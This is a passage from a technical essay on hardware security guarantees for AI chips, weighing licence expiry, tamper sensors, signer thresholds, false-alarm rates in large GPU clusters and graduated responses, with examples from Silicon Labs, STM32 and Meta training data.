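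Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting the work instead of the chip. An authority could sign a particular model with particular safeguards, and chips would run it even without a licence. The hospital's service would then keep running if the licence lapsed. But people may discover a dangerous use of the model years after the authority has signed it, and the authority can't withdraw its permission. The hospital would also need a new signature whenever it updated its model.

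### Destroying a chip by mistake

A chip whose licence has expired can work again once the licence is renewed, but burning out a chip's circuits disables it permanently. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This is a good answer to the fear that a hacker or a hostile government could destroy thousands of chips with one command.

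Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. But every additional sensor can also raise false alarms. If each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm in a year, an enclosure with ten sensors has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. A company with 100,000 enclosures would then lose about ten a year to false alarms.

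A company of that size could tolerate losing ten chips a year, but a single fault that affected many chips at once would be much worse. If the cooling fails in a data hall and the heat triggers the temperature sensors meant to detect attacks, thousands of enclosures could destroy their chips within minutes.

Requiring a person to confirm each alarm would avoid this, but the response may have to come within milliseconds to stop an attacker. Designers could have the chip erase its keys when it detects an ambiguous signal such as heat, and reserve destruction for a physical breach of the enclosure. An attacker might then try to make a breach look like overheating, so erasing the keys would still have to leave the chip unusable until someone has inspected it.

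Ansari argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection against it. A false alarm then only requires an inspector's visit. This standard seems the better choice wherever inspectors can get in, but it offers little protection against a government that expels them and keeps the chips.

### Who can restart the chips

After a mistaken shutdown, someone has to sign new licences. Petrie suggests that several regulators could share the power to sign, for example by requiring signatures from two-thirds of them. His main concern is a stolen signing key, but the number of signatures required also affects how easily owners can get their chips running again.

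Suppose there are three signers, and each is available 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

| Signatures required | Can one signer block a restart? | Can one signer license a smuggled chip? | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | No | Yes | 99.9999% |
| 2 of 3 | No | No | 99.97% |
| 3 of 3 | Yes | No | 97.03% |

Requiring two signatures for each licence looks best here. Someone who steals one key can't license a smuggled chip, and one government can't keep everyone else's chips switched off. Two governments that cooperate can still do either, so the signers should not all be close allies.

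Governments may also disagree about the rules. If the existing rules expire before enough signers approve new ones, every chip stops or falls back to its baseline. A group large enough to block an agreement can therefore cause a shutdown just by waiting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third flexHEG report, considers extending the existing rules while governments disagree. Chips would then keep running, but a government that likes the old rules could delay a necessary change as long as the extensions continued. Limiting the number of extensions would give both sides a reason to negotiate, but would risk a shutdown if they failed to agree.

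## How the cases compare, and how to choose a response

The six cases differ most in what stops after a failed check and in who can start it again.

| Case | What fails | Who or what can cause it | What continues | What the owner or user loses | Who bears the cost | Who can restore service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with a TPM | A measurement at boot, or its match with the expected value | Faulty firmware, an official update, someone who alters the boot software | The boot | A passing attestation, and sometimes the disk key | The user | Whoever holds the recovery key |
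| Server that repairs itself | The signature check on its firmware | A flash fault, a bad update, an intruder | Nothing until the repair ends | The server, during the repair | The owner | The server, if its backup is good; otherwise an administrator |
| Caliptra | An interrupted operation or a damaged record | A badly timed reset, an intruder, the host chip's own command | The host chip's computing | Valid attestations | Whoever relies on them | Anyone who can do a cold reset |
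| Nvidia GPU in confidential mode | Attestation, or a service it needs | An old driver, an outage, the server's owner | Models already loaded, and ordinary work | The key to an encrypted model | The customer who is waiting | The operator, Nvidia or the model provider, depending on the cause |
| Exported AI chip | The location report | Congestion, a dead chip, a smuggler | All computing | Possibly the next shipment | The operator and the inspectors | The operator, by accounting for the chip |
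| Proposed licensed chip | Licence renewal, or a tamper sensor | An outage, a smuggler, a government, a cooling fault | Nothing, or a limited set of functions | Computing | The chip's owner | The licence issuer, or nobody if the chip is destroyed |

In the bottom three rows, one party sets the policy and another bears the losses from false alarms. A model provider, for example, may lose little when an outage keeps its customer's servers from starting, but would bear most of the loss if someone stole the model. A party that chooses alone will usually consider only its own losses, so customers should negotiate the policy before they buy the servers.

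### How likely is tampering after a failed check?

If tampering is rare, a failed check may be weak evidence of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how weak. It needs three inputs:

- *p*, the share of machines that someone has tampered with
- *d*, the probability that a tampered machine fails the check
- *f*, the probability that a clean machine fails it

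A randomly chosen machine is tampered with and fails with probability *pd*. It is clean and fails with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The probability of tampering after a failure is the first of these as a share of their total:

P = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, *d* is 90 per cent and *f* is 1 in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, since manufacturers rarely publish real ones. Out of a million machines, 100 are tampered with and 90 of those fail the check. About 1,000 of the 999,900 clean machines fail too. So P is 90 out of about 1,090, or roughly 8 per cent.

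The owner also has to consider costs. Let M be the cost of letting a tampered machine carry on, and S the cost of stopping a clean one. Continuing after a failed check costs P × M on average, and stopping costs (1 − P) × S. Stopping is cheaper if

M / S > (1 − P) / P

which is about 11 with these inputs. If a false stop costs $1,000 in lost work, stopping pays only if a missed tamper would cost more than about $11,000. A server that holds customers' payment details easily meets that condition, but a desktop that displays a timetable in a lobby probably doesn't.

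Whether to stop a machine depends heavily on *p*. If someone has tampered with 1 machine in 100, P rises to 90 per cent, and stopping is worthwhile even if missed tampering does only a ninth as much harm as a false stop. At 1 in a million, P is below 0.1 per cent, and missed tampering has to do about 1,100 times as much harm as a false stop before stopping is worthwhile. The same failed check could justify stopping a GPU that has just passed through an unknown distributor, but not one that has never left a guarded building.

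### Sixteen thousand chips in one job

Large training jobs are usually synchronous, which means that all the GPUs must be working for the job to make progress. If each of *n* chips independently has a probability *q* of a false stop per day, the chance that at least one of them interrupts the job is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 16,384 chips and an illustrative *q* of 1 in 100,000, the chance of an interruption is about 15 per cent a day, or one interruption every six days on average.

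The false-alarm rate in the Bayes example would be far too high at this scale. If each chip had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing a check, about 16 would fail at each startup, and the job would almost never start with all its chips. Keeping the daily chance of a false stop to 1 per cent requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1.6 million per chip.

Smaller systems have a milder version of this problem. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a format for attesting processors and GPUs together. Under its "all-or-nothing" rule, the relying party should release secrets only if the verifier trusts every component. If each of nine components had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, nearly 1 per cent of honest requests would fail.

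### How often large clusters fail anyway

Ordinary breakdowns are far more common than the false stops assumed here. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained a Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. It also reports 17 failures in 55 days, some of them only slowdowns, on a cluster of 504 newer Nvidia B200 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give more recent figures from Meta, including an estimate for jobs with 100,000 GPUs. Dividing each count by the number of GPUs and days gives comparable rates:

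| Cluster | Reported failures | Rate per GPU per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 1 in 2,100 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 1 in 1,600 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 1 in 3,500, if each server has eight GPUs |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs (estimate) | One every 18 minutes | 1 in 1,250 |
| Illustrative false stops | None measured | 1 in 100,000 |

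Over Meta's 54 days, the illustrative rate would have added about 9 interruptions to the 419, and Meta's engineers might hardly have noticed the difference. A daily rate of 1 in 1,000 would have added nearly 900. A large cluster can therefore tolerate an imperfect security check, but only if the check is much more reliable than the GPUs.

The published rates cover faults in memory, processors, networks and software, so they are a baseline for comparison, not an estimate of *q*. They also change over time and between hardware generations. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of AMD GPUs newly introduced at Meta had more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed problems that appeared only at scale. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because they have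 more memory. An operator who sets an alarm threshold using one generation of hardware should measure the rate again on the next.

A system with many parts fails often even when each part is very reliable. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour.

### Making a false stop cheaper

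One stopped chip can leave all the others idle, so S depends on how quickly the job recovers. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronous job on about 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, which wastes nearly 17,000 GPU-hours. With a failure every 18 minutes, the job would do useful work only 44 per cent of the time.

Their remedy is to divide the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs each. After a failure, only the affected replica restarts while the others continue training. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80 per cent.

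The same design makes strict security checks easier to justify. If a false stop does 70 per cent less harm, the harm a missed tamper must do to justify stopping also falls by 70 per cent. Spare servers have a similar effect, because an operator can remove a suspect machine without leaving the job short of machines.

The operator first has to know which machine to remove. Salpekar and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Those failures made jobs hang, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would find a tampered machine that kept working normally.

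### When someone causes the failure on purpose

The calculations treat failures as random, but an attacker can choose which failure to cause and when. Suppose a fleet of a million machines has 1,000 read timeouts, none caused by an attacker, so the operator lets machines continue after a timeout. If attackers on 100 other machines learn of this policy and cause timeouts too, about 9 per cent of timeouts are malicious, and the policy lets all 100 of those machines continue.

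A device is therefore only as strict as its response to the failure that is easiest to cause. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide groups malformed, incomplete and tampered attestation reports together, and the verifier rejects them all, so an attacker gains nothing by making a forged report look corrupted.

The 90 per cent detection rate has a similar weakness. If it means the check catches nine known methods out of ten, an attacker with a device to practise on can use the tenth method every time. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on workloads disguised to avoid recognition, so the figure is little evidence of how well it would catch a determined evader.

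Attackers also exploit strictness. The 15 per cent figure is irrelevant to someone who wants to disrupt a 16,384-chip job, because they need to trigger a fail-closed response on only one chip and can do so again after each restart.

An attacker can also use up any grace period. For example, a smuggler with a 30-day licence would use the 7 extra days as well. Location checks are less exposed, since added delay can't make a distant chip look near.

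When defending against an attacker, it is better to compare the worst outcome of each policy than the average one. If a lenient policy could lead to the loss of a valuable model and a strict one could lose at most an afternoon's work, the strict policy is preferable even when most failures are not attacks. The choice is harder if the strict policy could also shut down a hospital.

### Checking again by a different route

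Many faults disappear on a second attempt. *Leto* cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73 per cent. These rates differ so much that an operator should measure its own.

A second check is most informative if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same inputs as before, a machine that fails two independent checks has a 98.8 per cent chance of having been tampered with, up from 8 per cent after one. Stopping the machine would then be justified even if a missed tamper did only about an eightieth as much harm as a false stop.

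The drawback is that only 81 per cent of tampered machines fail both checks. A machine that fails the first and passes the second still has a 0.9 per cent chance of having been tampered with, about 90 times the starting figure. Letting it run may be reasonable, but the failure should stay in its record.

Repeated checks are rarely independent in practice, because a worn memory cell, for example, can spoil every reading from it. If lasting faults like this cause half of all false alarms, two failures in a row raise the probability of tampering only to about 14 per cent.

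Silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error, is another reason to use different equipment for the second check. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to such errors, and that Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models. Salpekar and colleagues catch them by running identical training steps on different servers and comparing the results. Although these errors occurred in training, the same precaution applies to roots of trust. Having a separate chip read the firmware over its own connection and compute the hash itself is more useful than repeating the check on the same circuit.

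The rule for combining results also matters. Suppose each check independently catches a tampered machine 90 per cent of the time. If the machine gets three attempts and needs only one pass, it will get through 27 per cent of the time. This rule suits location checks, but not checks that sometimes miss tampering.

### Counting failures

Counters help because failures tend to cluster on particular machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. Counting each machine's failures would let operators find these servers much sooner than treating each failure as a separate event.

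A counter should also limit retries, because a server can otherwise keep restoring firmware that an attacker then corrupts again. Lablup found a similar pattern in 12 sequences of automatic restarts, with 73 attempts in all. Only four sequences ended in a working job, and most repeated a step that wasn't solving the problem. That 33.3 per cent success rate was nevertheless better than the 12.5 per cent for manual recovery.

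Lablup's system uses the GPU's error code to choose its response. After a memory page fault, it restarts the job on the same server. If a GPU has disappeared from the server's internal connections, the system isolates the server and moves the job to a spare. A root of trust could use the same approach for faults it can identify reliably, provided an attacker can't choose the error code.

### Silicon Labs' tamper levels

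Silicon Labs, which makes small processors for connected devices, already sells chips with graduated responses. According to Silicon Labs' *Overview* of the feature, the signals that can trigger a response include failed authentication, failed secure boot, voltage disturbances and, on some models, the opening of the case. Silicon Labs' *Tamper Responses* lists the levels that a manufacturer can assign to a signal:

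| Level | Name | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignore | Nothing |
| 1 | Interrupt | Notifies the software on the main processor |
| 2 | Filter | Adds one to a failure counter, and also notifies the software |
| 4 | Reset | Restarts the device |
| 7 | Erase OTP | Erases its one-time-programmable memory, which permanently disables the device |

The chip does not use levels 3, 5 and 6. Its counter returns to zero at regular intervals, and if it reaches a threshold first, that event can trigger any of the other responses. The manufacturer sets the threshold and the interval with two numbers, *a* from 0 to 7 and *b* from 0 to 31:

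threshold = 256 / 2ᵃ events

interval = 32 milliseconds × 2ᵇ

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the counter triggers a response after 32 events within 1.024 seconds. An occasional power dip won't reach that threshold, but an attacker could also stay below it with 31 events per interval, or about 2.6 million a day. At the other extreme, a threshold of two events in 795 days would catch a patient attacker but would also trigger a response on a device that has one accidental disturbance a year. Any reset also clears the counter, so a very long interval has little value on a device that people restart often.

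All signals at level 2 share one counter, so an attacker can't avoid the limit by alternating between sensors. However, one noisy sensor uses up the allowance for all the others.

The chip counts tamper resets separately because a disturbance that causes a reset during startup could otherwise make the device restart forever. After a set number of tamper resets, the chip enters a diagnostic mode in which the main processor stays off and only a few debugging commands work. A technician can then investigate, and a power-on reset ends the mode.

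Silicon Labs advises manufacturers to reserve the erase response (level 7) for signs of a real attack, such as several voltage disturbances in a short time. After an erase, the device can't start, connect to a debugger or recover its secrets, so a manufacturer that assigns this response to a single sensor reading is relying on that sensor never giving a false alarm.

### Switching off a tamper response with permission

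Technicians sometimes need to open a device that is set to destroy itself when someone opens it. Silicon Labs' *Tamper Disable* describes how they can get permission:

1. The device supplies its serial number and a random challenge.
2. The holder of a master key signs a certificate for that serial number, which lists the tamper signals the technician may relax.
3. A second key, which the certificate names, signs the request together with the challenge.
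4. The device checks both signatures and returns the chosen signals to their default levels.
5. The stricter levels come back at the next power-on or pin reset.

The permission works on only one device, and changing the challenge cancels it. It can't lower a signal below the level Silicon Labs built into the chip, so a stolen master key removes only the manufacturer's extra protection above that minimum.

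The automatic return to strict settings is safer than suspending BitLocker and relying on an administrator to turn it back on. However, if the power fails while the technician has the case open, the device may restart with the strict settings and erase itself. The manufacturer must also install the matching public key in advance so that the device can verify the permission.

### Reversible steps before irreversible ones

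Under the cost formula, destroying a chip needs much stronger evidence than resetting it. Destroying a GPU that works alone and has a five-year life loses about 260,000 times as much computing as a 10-minute restart. With P at 8 per cent, a restart is justified if a missed tamper would do more harm than 11 such restarts, but destroying the chip is justified only if a missed tamper would do more harm than about 2.9 million of them.

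Some chips let software confirm an alarm before anything irreversible happens. *Tamper and backup registers (TAMP)*, a chapter of the manual for STMicroelectronics' STM32 processors, describes a "potential" mode in which the hardware does not erase the secrets when it detects tampering. Software can make further checks and then start the erasure. This prevents some false alarms from erasing the secrets, but an attacker who already controls the software can leave them in place.

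A delayed shutdown, like the one Boot Guard offers, is much less dangerous if the suspect firmware can't reach valuable keys in the meantime. A key broker can easily withhold those keys at once and release them later.

For a GPU server that fails a check during a large training job, a sensible order would be:

1. The key broker stops releasing keys to the server, and the operator moves its share of the job to a spare.
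2. A separate component repeats the measurement.
3. The server does a cold reset or restores its firmware, and attests again.
4. If it fails again or reaches its failure limit, the operator disconnects it and sends someone to inspect it.
5. If the inspector finds signs of tampering, the owner replaces the keys and keeps the hardware as evidence.

No step in this sequence destroys a chip, and an honest owner with a bad memory cell loses the use of one server for a few hours or days. The sequence works only if the operator cooperates and an inspector can get access, so it doesn't suit chips that a hostile government might seize.
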